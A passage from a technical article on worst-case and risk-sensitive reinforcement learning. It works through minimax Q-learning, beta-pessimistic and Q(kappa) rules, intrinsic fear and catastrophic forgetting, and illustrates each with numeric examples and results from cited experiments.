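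The agent also ignores later rewards, because in the worst case there are no later steps. It therefore ranks actions exactly as an agent with γ = 0 would. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 0 and leads to a state where the agent can earn 1,000 a step, while another gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state where it can earn nothing. If every action in both states has a hazard, the agent chooses the second action.

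A small example by Coraluppi and Marcus has the same structure. The agent chooses one of three actions, receives a fixed penalty immediately, and then receives a second penalty that depends on chance. There is no discounting, and lower totals are better.

| Action | Cost now | Cost later | Expected total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 2, with probability 0.5 each | 1.00 | 2.00 |
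| 2 | 0.01 | 1 with probability 0.98, 0 or 2 with probability 0.01 each | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | always 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The example was designed to test a different criterion, an exponential one that penalises variability, and it showed that this criterion can select action 2 even though action 1 is better on both totals. The worst-case criterion selects action 3, because that action can't lead to a later cost of 2. Without action 3, it would rank action 1 above action 2, because their worst later costs are the same and action 1's immediate cost is 0.01 lower. It would do so even though the chance of that worst later cost is 50% with action 1 and 1% with action 2. The ordinary average also favours action 1 by 0.01, so action 1 is a reasonable choice for someone who will face the decision many times. It is an odd choice for a method meant to avoid bad outcomes, since most cautious people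 would gladly accept an extra 0.01 in immediate cost for such a large reduction in risk.

### If the catastrophe cannot strike at once

In many tasks, an agent has to pass through a few safe states before it can get into trouble. If a catastrophe can first strike on step k, there are k − 1 steps of delay before it, and the agent discounts the payoff accordingly. With no other rewards along the way, the worst-case value is

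−γᵏ⁻¹M

Discounting makes later catastrophes count less, so the worst-case value depends on the earliest step at which one can occur. With γ = 0.9 and M = 100, the value is −100 if that step is step 1, −90 if it is step 2 and about −38.7 if it is step 10.

The agent can therefore rank policies again, but it ranks them by how early a disaster could happen. For example, the robot might have two routes through the warehouse. On the first, it has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fall on step 2 and is safe afterwards. On the second, it is safe for nine steps and certain to fall on step 10. The worst-case values are −90 and −38.7, so the agent chooses the second route, even though the first has a far better expected value (−0.00009 versus −38.7).

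The agent prefers a later disaster only because discounting shrinks the penalty, not because the delay gives it time to react. If it could react in a useful way, the model would contain an action that avoids the fall, and the worst-case value would already reflect it. With γ = 0.99, the same two routes score −99 and about −91.4, but without discounting they both score −100 and are tied again.

Rewards earned before the catastrophe also count, so timing alone determines the order only when the routes give the same rewards along the way. A route that gives a reward of 10 per step until a first possible catastrophe on step 5 has a worst-case value of about −31.2. One that gives 1 per step until a first possible catastrophe on step 10 has a value of about −32.6. The first route ranks slightly higher because its larger rewards make up for the earlier catastrophe. The agent adds up the rewards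 it is certain to collect before disaster first becomes possible, then assumes that the disaster happens. The worst-case value therefore reflects how long the agent is guaranteed to survive on each route, but if a route has a tiny hazard on step 1, the value ignores the thousands of steps the agent would probably last.

### If one action is perfectly safe

The penalty shrinks towards zero if the agent can keep putting off the first possible catastrophe. The simplest way to do so is to stay somewhere safe. Add an action "stay" to the A/B example, which pays nothing, has no hazard and leaves the agent free to stay again. Its worst-case value is 0. The value of choosing A for one step is

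min( −100, 10 + 0.9 × 0 ) = −100

so the agent stays, and it does so forever. It gives up an expected value of 100.0 to avoid a hazard of one in a million. An agent that maximised expected value would prefer A to staying as long as A's hazard was below 1/11, or about 9%.

Reducing the hazard does not change the worst-case choice unless the hazard reaches zero. The next table shows how the two values of A change as its hazard falls.

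| Hazard of A | Expected value of A | Worst-case value of A | Worst-case agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 | −100 | stay |
| 0.000001 | 100.0 | −100 | stay |
| 0.000000000001 | 100.0 | −100 | stay |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | A |

As the probability of the hazard falls, the expected value rises smoothly towards 100. The worst-case value doesn't change until the probability is exactly zero, when it jumps by 200. This makes the criterion difficult to use with real hazards, which engineers can often reduce but rarely eliminate, because even a thousandfold reduction in the probability leaves the worst-case value the same.

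The agent will even accept a penalty on every step to avoid all risk. If staying carries a penalty of 9.99 a step, its worst-case value is −99.9, which is still higher than −100. The agent therefore chooses a certain loss of 99.9 over an expected gain of 100.0. It stops preferring to stay only when the penalty reaches 10 a step.

The minimax criterion allows some gambles. Suppose an action usually yields 10 but has a small chance of ending the task with a payoff of 2. Its worst-case value is 2, so the agent prefers it to staying, which has a lower value. The agent prefers a safe action to a hazardous one only when the hazardous action has a lower worst case, regardless of how likely that worst case is.

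According to García and Fernández, the criterion is criticized as too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. This criticism fits the present case well, since the agent rejects A because of an event that would probably take a million steps to occur. It fits the original tie less well, because there the agent doesn't reject anything and would be just as indifferent if the hazards were 10% and 50%, which are not rare.

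A tiny change to the model can also turn one case into the other. Suppose the designer learns that a shelf could fall on a robot that is standing still, and gives "stay" a hazard of one in a billion. The worst-case value of staying drops from 0 to −100, and all the actions tie again. The agent, which had always refused to choose A, now has no preference between A, B and staying. The correction would barely change ordinary expected values. A worst-case agent's behaviour can therefore depend on whether someone rounded a tiny probability down to zero, a choice people often make for convenience when they build a model.

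### Ties without any catastrophe

The tie doesn't need a disaster. Consider a robot that has to reach a charging point. Every move costs 1, and every move has a probability of 0.1 of failing, in which case the robot stays where it is. The task ends when it arrives. The worst case is that every move fails and the robot never gets there, at a total cost of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, every policy has a worst-case value of −10 from every square except the charging point. This value satisfies the fixed-point equation because, if the current square has a value of −10, a failed move gives −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, and a successful move can't give less.

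An endless run of failures has probability zero, but any finite run has positive probability, and longer runs bring the return as close to −10 as we like. Twenty failures in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and lower the return by about 8.78. The worst-case value is −10, the limit of these returns, even though a robot that keeps heading for the charging point will eventually reach it with probability 1.

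For a route of d moves, the expected value is −10 · [1 − (0.81/0.91)ᵈ], which gives the figures below.

| Behaviour | Expected value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Route of 3 moves | −2.95 | −10 |
| Route of 20 moves | −9.03 | −10 |
| Driving in circles forever | −10 | −10 |

The worst case is the same whether the robot takes the short route, takes the long route or never heads for the charging point. A reward of 1,000 on arrival doesn't change this, because in the worst case the robot never collects it. This version may be more troubling than the A/B example, since nothing in it is dangerous. A designer could easily include ordinary failures, such as slipping wheels or dropped objects, in a simulation without suspecting that they would give every policy the same value.

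Every policy looks equally bad in both examples because bad luck alone can bring any policy's return down to the lowest in the whole problem, or as close to it as we like. A catastrophe does this in one step, while repeated failures do it gradually. Random rewards with no lower limit can have the same effect. For instance, if every payoff includes normally distributed noise, every action's worst-case value is minus infinity.

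A perfectly reliable route breaks the tie just as a perfectly safe action does. If the 20 moves of the long route never fail, its return is certain to be about −8.78, and the robot prefers it because that is higher than the short route's −10. The robot's average penalty is then almost three times what it would have been on the short route, where it would usually have lost a move or two at most.

A limit on consecutive failures would also restore the ranking. If a failed move always resets the wheels, so that the next attempt is certain to succeed, then in the worst case every move takes two attempts. The short route scores −4.69 and the long one −9.85, so the robot takes the short route to the charging point. But if any number of failures in a row can still occur, both routes score −10 again, even if the chance that the reset fails is one in a billion.

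## How do the values change as rare events are observed?

The ties described so far are in the final worst-case values, which a learning agent can take a very long time to reach. A catastrophe has no effect on the table until the agent first sees it, and then its effect is permanent.

### Waiting for the first sighting

Suppose an action ends the task with a payoff of 10, or −100 if a catastrophe occurs, which has probability ε = 0.001. The action's expected value is 9.89 and its worst-case value is −100. If tries are independent, the agent has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of seeing no catastrophe in n tries.

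| Tries | Chance of no sighting |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

An agent first sees the rare event after 1/ε = 1,000 tries on average, but more than a third of agents will not have seen it by then. An agent's entry is 10 before the first sighting and −100 afterwards. Averaging the entries of many agents after 1,000 tries would give about −60, a value that no agent has.

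The next table follows an agent that sees its first catastrophe on try 1,000 and then gets only good payoffs.

| Update rule | Just after the sighting | 50 tries later | 5,000 tries later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, rate 1/n | 9.89 | 9.90 | 9.98 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, constant rate 0.1 | −1 | 9.94 | 10.00 |

With a constant learning rate, the estimate drops sharply, but almost all trace of the catastrophe is gone within 50 tries.

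An entry that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, studied a simpler relative of Heger's algorithm that permanently rules out an action at the first sign of harm. He proved that its set of permitted actions eventually stops changing, but noted that in practice it may be impossible to tell when this has happened. A run of harmless tries only limits how large the probability of harm is likely to be. If each try independently causes harm with probability ε, the chance of n harmless tries in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 harmless tries are good evidence against a probability above 0.1%, but almost no evidence against a probability of one in a million.

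### The bias against often-tried actions

Suppose a robot can choose between a main route and a spare route, both with the payoffs and hazard above. It has tried the main route 3,000 times and the spare route 100 times, so the chance that it has seen a catastrophe is 95% on the main route and about 10% on the spare one. There is an 86% chance that only the main route's entry has dropped, in which case the robot prefers the spare route. The chance of the reverse is about 0.5%, and otherwise the two entries are equal. The robot's preference therefore depends on how often it has tried each route, until both entries have dropped and the routes tie.

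The bias can also hide a real difference in safety. If the spare route's hazard is 0.01, ten times that of the main route, the robot still has a 35% chance of ranking the spare route higher and only a 3% chance of correctly ranking the main route higher. On average, 3,000 tries of the main route produce three catastrophes, while 100 tries of the spare route produce one, so the safer route is more likely to have a low entry.

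An agent usually tries some actions more often than others, because it mostly takes the actions with the highest values. Suppose the agent can choose between A and B from the earlier example on every step. A earns 10 a step with a hazard of one in a million, and B earns 1 a step with a hazard of one in a hundred. A greedy agent with high starting values settles on A and sees its first catastrophe after a million steps on average. The entry for A then drops to −100 while the entry for B is still positive, so when the agent starts again it switches to B, which has ten thousand times the hazard. After about another 100 steps, B also leads to a catastrophe and its entry drops to −100, so the two actions tie.

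### Ordinary noise

Entries can keep falling even if nothing dangerous ever happens. Suppose an action's payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance of a payoff at least x standard deviations below the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The lowest of n payoffs should be near the point where this chance is 1/n, which is about σ√(2 ln n) below the mean. This formula somewhat overstates the drop, as the table shows.

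| Tries | Average lowest payoff, relative to the mean | −σ√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54σ | −2.15σ |
| 100 | −2.51σ | −3.03σ |
| 10,000 | −3.85σ | −4.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | −4.86σ | −5.26σ |

The entry falls more and more slowly, but it has no lower bound. This creates the same bias against often-tried actions. Suppose action X has an average payoff of 5, action Y has an average payoff of 4.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 tries of X and 10 of Y, their entries will be around 1.15 and 2.96, so the agent prefers Y. A greedy agent returns to X only after Y gives a payoff below 1.15, which takes about 2,500 tries of Y on average.

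Real rewards usually have a lower limit, so the entries settle. But in a longer task, the worst case includes bad luck on every step. If noise can lower each reward by at most 3 and γ is 0.9, it can lower the worst-case value by up to 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

### Faults and past dangers

A false reading from a faulty sensor, or a danger that engineers have since removed, leaves a low value that only a reset can correct. Even a very rare fault can eventually lower the value of an action that the agent takes often.

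Suppose a sensor falsely reports a payoff of −100 once in 100,000 readings. After 50,000 tries, the entry for a perfectly safe action has a 39% chance of holding a false −100, and after a million tries it almost certainly holds one. In a plain average of 50,000 payoffs, one such reading would change the estimate by about 0.002.

Engineers could reset the entries from time to time, but the agent would then have to experience each remaining danger again before avoiding it. They could also require several sightings before the agent rejects an action. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses both a strict rule and a more tolerant one. Under the strict rule, no hazard is acceptable, so the agent drops an action at its first harmful result. The tolerant rule accepts a small hazard, which makes a single harmful result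 too little evidence, so the agent runs a statistical test that it updates after every try.

For example, suppose a designer wants to reject hazards above 1%, accepts those up to 0.5%, and allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable action. The test adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to an action's score after each harmful result and subtracts about 0.005 after each harmless one. The agent drops the action when the score reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. This takes at least five harmful results, so one sensor fault can't rule out an action, but the agent has more accidents before it drops a dangerous one. An action with a hazard just above 1% produces its first harmful result after about 100 tries on average. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent drops it after an average of at most about 1,540 tries, which would include around 15 harmful results.

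Permanent memory helps when a danger disappears for long periods and then returns. In an example by Ameloot, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another alternates between 5 for 800 tries and −10 for the next 800. He simulated ordinary Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.25, and its estimate for the changing action kept rising and falling with the rewards. At that rate, an old estimate keeps only about 1% of its weight after 16 more tries. A learner that stores the worst reward rejects the changing action after the first −10 and never returns to it. That is also the better choice on average, because the changing action's mean reward is −2.5.

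### Why deep Q-networks forget catastrophes

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described the opposite failure in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*: an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, then forgets how. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q values with a neural network instead of a table. A DQN usually learns from samples of stored experience. Early in training, these samples include many catastrophes, so the network learns low values for the actions that lead to them. As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, fewer of the samples contain them. Updates for other states change the same network weights and can eventually erase the low values. The agent then repeats its old mistakes and has to learn from them again.

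A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the network stops being trained on the penalty once the catastrophes are no longer in its stored experience. A table avoids the problem because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

Lipton and colleagues built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the failure. A player moves left or right on a hill of length 1 and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past either edge. Each move changes its position by 0.01, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but after more training it moved right in every position and fell off the top. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failures settled at a constant rate instead of falling to zero.

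Heger's criterion would have the opposite difficulty with Adventure Seeker. In theory, normally distributed noise could throw the player off the hill from any position in a single step, so moving left and moving right have the same worst-case value. From the middle of the hill, such a fall would take a push of about 50 standard deviations, which no learner will ever see. In practice, a table-based learner would therefore learn about falls only near the edges, and would never find that the two moves have equal values.

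### A learned predictor of danger

Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method trains a second neural network to predict how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the agent stores the last few states before it as examples of danger and the earlier states of the same run as examples of safety. It keeps the two sets separate and draws half of every training batch from each, so examples of danger remain in the training data however rare catastrophes become.

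The agent subtracts λF(s′) from the ordinary Q-learning target, where F(s′) is the predicted danger of the next state and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, a predicted danger of 0.5 lowers the target by 20. F tends to overstate the true probability of catastrophe because dangerous states are much more common in the training samples than in ordinary play. But F still tends to be higher for states that lead to catastrophe more often, whereas Heger's worst-case values don't depend on how often catastrophe follows.

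All the intrinsic-fear agents stopped falling in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs, and the method also did far better than the plain DQN in Cart-Pole. The results in three Atari video games, where the experimenters counted each lost life as a catastrophe, were more mixed:

- In Asteroids, the intrinsic-fear agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives.
- In Seaquest, it earned more reward but lost lives at a similar rate.
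- In Freeway, it learned to score, while the plain DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes.

How early the network predicted danger also mattered. In Cart-Pole, some agents that predicted danger only a few steps ahead survived for millions of steps, while others failed often. In the bad runs, the network predicted danger only five moves before the failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning period to 20 steps. They also tried training the DQN more often on past catastrophes, without a danger predictor, but this didn't improve on the plain DQN.

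The penalty provably reduces average reward only slightly if danger is avoidable. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the danger predictor is accurate, and an optimal policy visits danger states with probability at most q. The policy learned with the penalty then loses at most λq in average reward, which is 0.005 when λ = 0.5 and q = 0.01. If catastrophe is always close, however, q can be near 1 and the guarantee becomes very weak. The method also needs examples of catastrophes before it can predict them, so like minimax Q-learning it doesn't protect against dangers that haven't yet occurred in its experience.

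### Later evidence on forgetting

Later experiments support the explanation that networks forget. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) found that an agent playing Pong attempted fewer catastrophes only when its learning rate was set to zero, which suggests that the attempts came from forgetting rather than random action choice.

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) tests whether methods designed for safety also forget when the environment changes. It compares constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward subject to a limit on average safety cost, with PPO+EWC, which penalises changes to network weights that were important for earlier tasks. CPO forgot more, while PPO+EWC earned more reward by disregarding safety.

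In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on three simulated robots. One was a running robot that repeatedly lost and regained a leg, and it incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. The table gives averages over five training runs for four of the methods. Forgetting is the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, as a fraction of the range of rewards. PPO is a standard method with no special provision for safety or memory, and Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with a penalty for safety violations.

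| Method | Forgetting | Safety cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 2,079 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 1,536 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 2,037 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 1,631 |

CPO kept costs low but forgot the most. Safety constraints don't always make forgetting worse, though. CPPO-PID, another constrained method, had the same forgetting score as PPO and a cost of 577. Forgetting scores measure lost reward, so they don't directly show whether a robot forgot how to behave safely.

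A robot-arm experiment gives more direct evidence. The arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug while it performed a series of tasks. CPO's safety violations rose sharply when the task changed, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same, and rose again when the arm returned to a task it had already practised. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

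## What did experiments in random environments find?

In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested minimax Q-learning in a cliff world with random moves. In a cliff world, the agent has to cross a grid from a start to a goal without stepping off a cliff between them. Gaskett's agent always took the action with the highest Q-value. According to García and Fernández, he found the algorithm so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and the agent never reached the goal. Their account gives no returns or success rates.

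A likely explanation is that random moves can make all the actions in a square tie, even in squares where no fall is possible on the next step. Suppose that on one step in ten the agent moves in a random direction instead of the one it chose. Every action can then lead to every neighbouring square, so all the actions in a square have the same support. Writing V(s′) for the best worst-case value available in s′, the fixed-point equation becomes

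Q̂*(s, a) = min over all neighbouring squares s′ of [ r(s, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

The chosen action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so every action in a square has the same value. Values still differ between squares. If each move gives a reward of −1, a fall ends the task with a reward of −100 and γ is 0.9, a square beside the cliff is worth −100, a square one row further back is worth −91, and the next row is worth −82.9. But the agent can't use these differences to choose an action, because each action could lead to any neighbouring square, so the converged table doesn't help it find the goal.

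García and Fernández don't describe how Gaskett made the moves random, so this may not be exactly what happened in his experiment. But the argument applies to any grid where every move might go in any direction, however small the chance of a wrong turn.

### Gaskett's β-pessimistic rule

Gaskett proposed a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning. It averages over experience as ordinary Q-learning does, but gives the next state a lower value:

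Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · ( (1 − β) · max over b of Q(s′, b) + β · min over b of Q(s′, b) ) ]

The parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández print the rule without the factor (1 − α) on the old estimate. In that form, the entry for an action that always gives a reward of 4 would grow without limit.

Like Soffair and colleagues, they equate β = 1 with Heger's algorithm, although the minimum here is taken over the agent's own actions, not over chance outcomes. With β = 1, the values are those of an agent that takes its worst action at every later step, while chance outcomes occur with their usual probabilities.

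The earlier choice between "short" and "long" shows the difference. With β = 1, the value of "enter" is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which happens to equal Heger's value. Heger's agent then chooses "long", because "short" could give a reward of −20. Gaskett's agent chooses "short", because its average reward is 7, compared with 4 for "long".

Probabilities therefore still matter under Gaskett's rule. For example, an agent might be able to choose on every step between the earlier actions A and B, whose hazards have probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred.

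| Rule | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (ordinary Q-learning) | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 53.0 | 42.6 |
| β = 1 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Minimax Q-learning | −100 | −100 |

B's value is 89.1 in the top row because the agent takes B only once and then returns to A. A's value is about 10 points higher than B's at every setting of β, whereas minimax Q-learning can't distinguish between the two actions.

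The rule's weakness is that an action the agent would never take can lower the values of all the others. Adding an action that deliberately causes the catastrophe lowers the value of A at β = 0.5 from 53.0 to −63.6. Every square along the edge of a cliff offers such an action, since the agent could step off. A β of 0.5 therefore makes the agent extremely cautious in a cliff world, because it values those squares as if it would choose its worst move half the time. This fits the one result García and Fernández report for the rule, in which Gaskett's agent with β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as minimax Q-learning, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

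### An elixir that is sometimes poison

Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, combined average and worst-case values in a different way. Their agent keeps an ordinary Q-table and, next to it, a table Q_worst that it updates with Heger's rule. It then chooses the action with the highest score

Q_fear(s, a) = d · Q(s, a) + (1 − d) · Q_worst(s, a)

if Q_worst(s, a) is at or below a threshold L, and Q_fear(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise. The "daring factor" d lies between 0 and 1. Malfaz and Salichs call it β, but it works in the opposite direction to Gaskett's β, since a high value makes the agent bolder. Neither table depends on d, so a designer can change the agent's caution without training it again.

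The experiments tested the method in CoffeeMud, a text-based role-playing game with rooms and corridors. The agent gradually becomes hungry and thirsty, and it becomes weaker as it moves. Its wellbeing is 100 minus the sum of these three needs, and its reward is the change in wellbeing. Food, water and medicine each reliably reduce one need to zero. An elixir removes all three needs 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it is poisonous and raises each by 4, which lowers wellbeing by 12.

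The elixir is often the best choice on average. For example, if hunger is 4, thirst is 2 and weakness is 1, eating raises wellbeing by 4, while the elixir raises it by an average of 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 12 = 6.05.

The agent learned for 45,000 steps. Malfaz and Salichs then stopped the learning and lowered d in stages over another 30,000 steps, with L set to −12.

| Daring factor | Behaviour |
|---|---|
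| 1 | drank the elixir when hungry or thirsty; wellbeing was high on average, with occasional drops from poisoning |
| 0.8 | drank the elixir 21 times, probably when thirsty, because water and elixir then had very similar scores |
| Low values | stopped drinking the elixir and was no longer poisoned |

When the agent was weak, or had no pressing need, it took medicine at every setting.

The experiment shows that the mixture can change an agent's behaviour in the intended direction, but it was a single run. With 21 drinks and a 5% chance of poison in each, we would expect about one poisoning, and there is a 34% chance of none. Counts this small can't show precisely how the risk changes with d.

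At low values of d, the agent also stopped walking to the elixir and picking it up, because the worst-case values of those actions had fallen below −12 too. Malfaz and Salichs take the maximum only over later actions that involve the same object, so the worst-case value of fetching the elixir leaves out most of the agent's alternatives to drinking it. Under Heger's usual rule, fetching the elixir would be harmless because the agent could still choose to eat food instead.

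When d = 0, their algorithm is the same as Heger's only for actions whose worst-case value is at or below the threshold, although they write that the two algorithms are the same. An action that could cost 11 still keeps its average score.

### What the mixture does with probabilities

When a safe alternative exists, the mixture responds only weakly to the probability of the bad outcome. Take "short" and "long" again, with L = −12. "Long" keeps its score of 4, and "short" scores

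7d − 20(1 − d) = 27d − 20

so the agent chooses "short" only if d is above about 0.89. If the chance of the bad payoff falls from one in ten to one in a million, the average payoff rises to almost 10 and the limit falls to 0.80. An agent with d = 0.75 refuses the gamble in both cases, and would still refuse it if the chance were one in a trillion.

When all the worst-case values tie, the daring factor stops making any difference to the ranking. Suppose every action in a state has a worst-case value of −M, and −M is below the threshold. For any two actions a and b,

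Q_fear(s, a) − Q_fear(s, b) = d·Q(s, a) − (1 − d)M − d·Q(s, b) + (1 − d)M = d · [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ]

The terms in M cancel, so if d is above zero, the difference has the same sign as the difference in averages, and the mixture ranks the actions as ordinary Q-learning would. If −M is above the threshold, the agent uses the averages anyway. The actions tie only when d = 0 and −M is at or below the threshold.

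This solves the problem with A and B. At d = 0.1, A scores −80.0 and B scores −81.1, so the agent correctly chooses A. But the agent is then no more cautious than an ordinary Q-learner. Suppose it has to make a single choice between two actions that can both end in a payoff of −100:

| Action | Usual payoff | Hazard | Average | Score at d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0.000001 | 10.0 | −98.900 |
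| Reckless | 25 | 0.1 | 12.5 | −98.875 |

A designer who sets d to 0.01 presumably wants a very timid agent, but the agent still accepts a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to gain 2.5 on average, just as it would with d = 1. If the careful action had no hazard, the same agent would choose it by a wide margin. The elixir experiment couldn't reveal this problem because food, water and medicine were never harmful.

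The cancellation also requires the agent to have seen a catastrophe from each action. If it has seen one from A but not from B, then A scores about 0 at d = 0.5, while B keeps its average of 89.1. The agent therefore switches to B, the more dangerous action, as minimax Q-learning does in the same situation.

### Preparing for a loss of control

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, gave Gaskett's formula a more concrete meaning. They had in mind systems such as power grids and transport networks, in which an attacker or a fault might occasionally take over part of the controls. Their Q(κ) algorithm uses the target

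r + γ · [ (1 − κ) · max over b of Q(s′, b) + κ · min over b of Q(s′, b) ]

This is Gaskett's target with κ in place of β. κ is the probability that an attacker controls the agent's next action and picks the one with the lowest value. The designer sets κ, so the agent can prepare for attacks that it has never experienced. Klima and colleagues also allow other kinds of interference, such as a random fault, where the average over all actions replaces the minimum.

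Suppose an agent can finish with one move beside a cliff, or take a three-move detour on which even an attacker could do no harm. Each move costs 1, a fall ends the task with −100, and there is no discounting. The square beside the cliff is worth

(1 − κ) · (−1) + κ · (−100) = −1 − 99κ

and the detour is worth −3. The agent takes the detour if κ is above 2/99, or about 2%. If attacks belonged to the environment, an agent with Heger's worst-case values would take the detour however unlikely they were.

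If κ shrinks to zero during learning, Q(κ) converges to the values of ordinary Q-learning, under the usual conditions on visits, rewards and learning rates. Klima and colleagues prove this by comparing the two algorithms' targets, which differ by γκ times the gap between the best and worst action values in the next state. This difference goes to zero as κ does. If κ stays constant and γ is below 1, Littman and Szepesvári's general theory guarantees convergence to different values.

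The same comparison shows how far apart the two sets of final values can be. If S is the largest gap between the best and worst action values in any state of the final Q(κ) table, no entry differs from its ordinary value by more than

γκS / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and S = 20, the limit is 1.8 for κ = 0.01 and 0.18 for κ = 0.001. Cutting the risk tenfold cuts the limit tenfold but would not change Heger's values.

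### Tests with cliffs and puddles

Klima and colleagues tested Q(κ) in two grid worlds. In the cliff world, each move carried a penalty of 1, and a fall carried a penalty of 100 and sent the agent back to the start. In the puddle world, two agents steered one robot, one controlling its vertical moves and the other its horizontal moves. The penalties were the same, with puddles in place of the cliff. An attacker could control only one of the two agents at a time.

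Klima and colleagues compared Q(κ) with ordinary Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. The last two are similar to Q-learning, but their targets depend on how the agent behaves, including its random exploration, and not only on its best next action. They also built a version of Expected SARSA that accounts for attacks in the same way as Q(κ).

In one set of tests, agents learned under three conditions: fully reliable moves, a 10% chance of a random action, and a 10% chance of an attack. Early performance was the average return over the first 100 episodes, across 300 trials, and long-run performance was the average return over 100,000 episodes, across 10 trials. With κ = 0.1, both new methods did better than the others early on, especially under attack. Over the long run, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

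In another set of tests, the agents trained for 100,000 episodes with reliable moves and no attacks, then faced 50,000 episodes with an attack probability between 0.001 and 0.2 in each state. In these tests, κ matched the true probability. In the puddle world, Q(κ) did best at every attack probability. Even at 0.001, it found a route as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. Its advantage was smaller in the cliff world, where Expected SARSA or SARSA sometimes did about as well. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the layout, which offers few safe routes that avoid a large loss of reward.

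These tests used no discounting (γ = 1), but the convergence argument for a constant κ requires γ to be below 1. The results are therefore evidence that the method can work even when that condition is not met.

### When the designer misjudges the risk

A designer will rarely know the exact probability of an attack. Klima and colleagues therefore fixed the assumed probability, κ, at 0.1 and varied the true probability around that value. Their methods still beat the others in most cases. Their methods had a clear lead in the puddle world and performed about as well as SARSA in the cliff world, where SARSA's results varied widely between runs.

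An earlier experiment shows more clearly when a wrong estimate of the attack probability hurts performance. In *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) used a puddle world with a penalty of 1,000. Q-learning found a route of 6 moves, as did Q(κ) with κ = 0.001 and κ = 0.01, but Q(κ) with κ = 0.1 took a safer route of 8 moves. The agents trained for 200,000 episodes without attacks and were then tested with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. The results below are from tests in which the two agents could communicate.

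| Assumed probability κ | True probabilities at which Q(κ) beat the standard methods |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and above |

An estimated attack probability of 0.01 was still useful when attacks were five times as common. An estimate of 0.1 lost its advantage when attacks were rarer than assumed, probably because the agent lost reward by making two extra moves in every episode. With a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a puddle, those moves improve the expected return only if they reduce the chance of hitting one by at least about 0.2 percentage points per episode. When the agents couldn't communicate, Q(κ) with κ = 0.01 still clearly beat Q-learning and SARSA but did only about as well as Expected SARSA.

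Neither set of experiments included Heger's minimax Q-learning, but we can work out what it would have learned in these worlds. If it trained with reliable moves and no attacks, its values would equal those of ordinary Q-learning, so they would not favor staying away from the edge, and it would be unprepared for attacks. If it trained with random actions, every action would have the same possible outcomes, so all actions would tie and the algorithm could not choose a route. The same would happen under attack if the attacker picked the move with the lowest worst-case value, because that move's result would then be a possible outcome of every action.

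### How rare an event can these simulations test?

An agent's behavior is easier to explain in a small world. In the puddle world, for example, Klima and colleagues could count the moves on each route and see how far it stayed from the puddles. But very small risks are hard to measure by running episodes. On a route of 6 moves, an attack probability of 0.001 per move produces about 300 attacks in 50,000 episodes, which is enough for a comparison. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance of no attacks. Policy A's hazard is that small, so a test of this length would usually show only its reward. In a small world with known probabilities, solving the value equations directly is better, as in the tables for A and B.

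The agents in these experiments could also recover from accidents. The poisoned agent in CoffeeMud could eat, drink and take medicine, and an agent that fell off the cliff in the 2019 tests went back to the start and tried again. A method that earns a higher average return under these conditions may still have too many accidents to use on a robot that a single accident would destroy.

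## Which measures of risk still tell a small chance of catastrophe from a large one?

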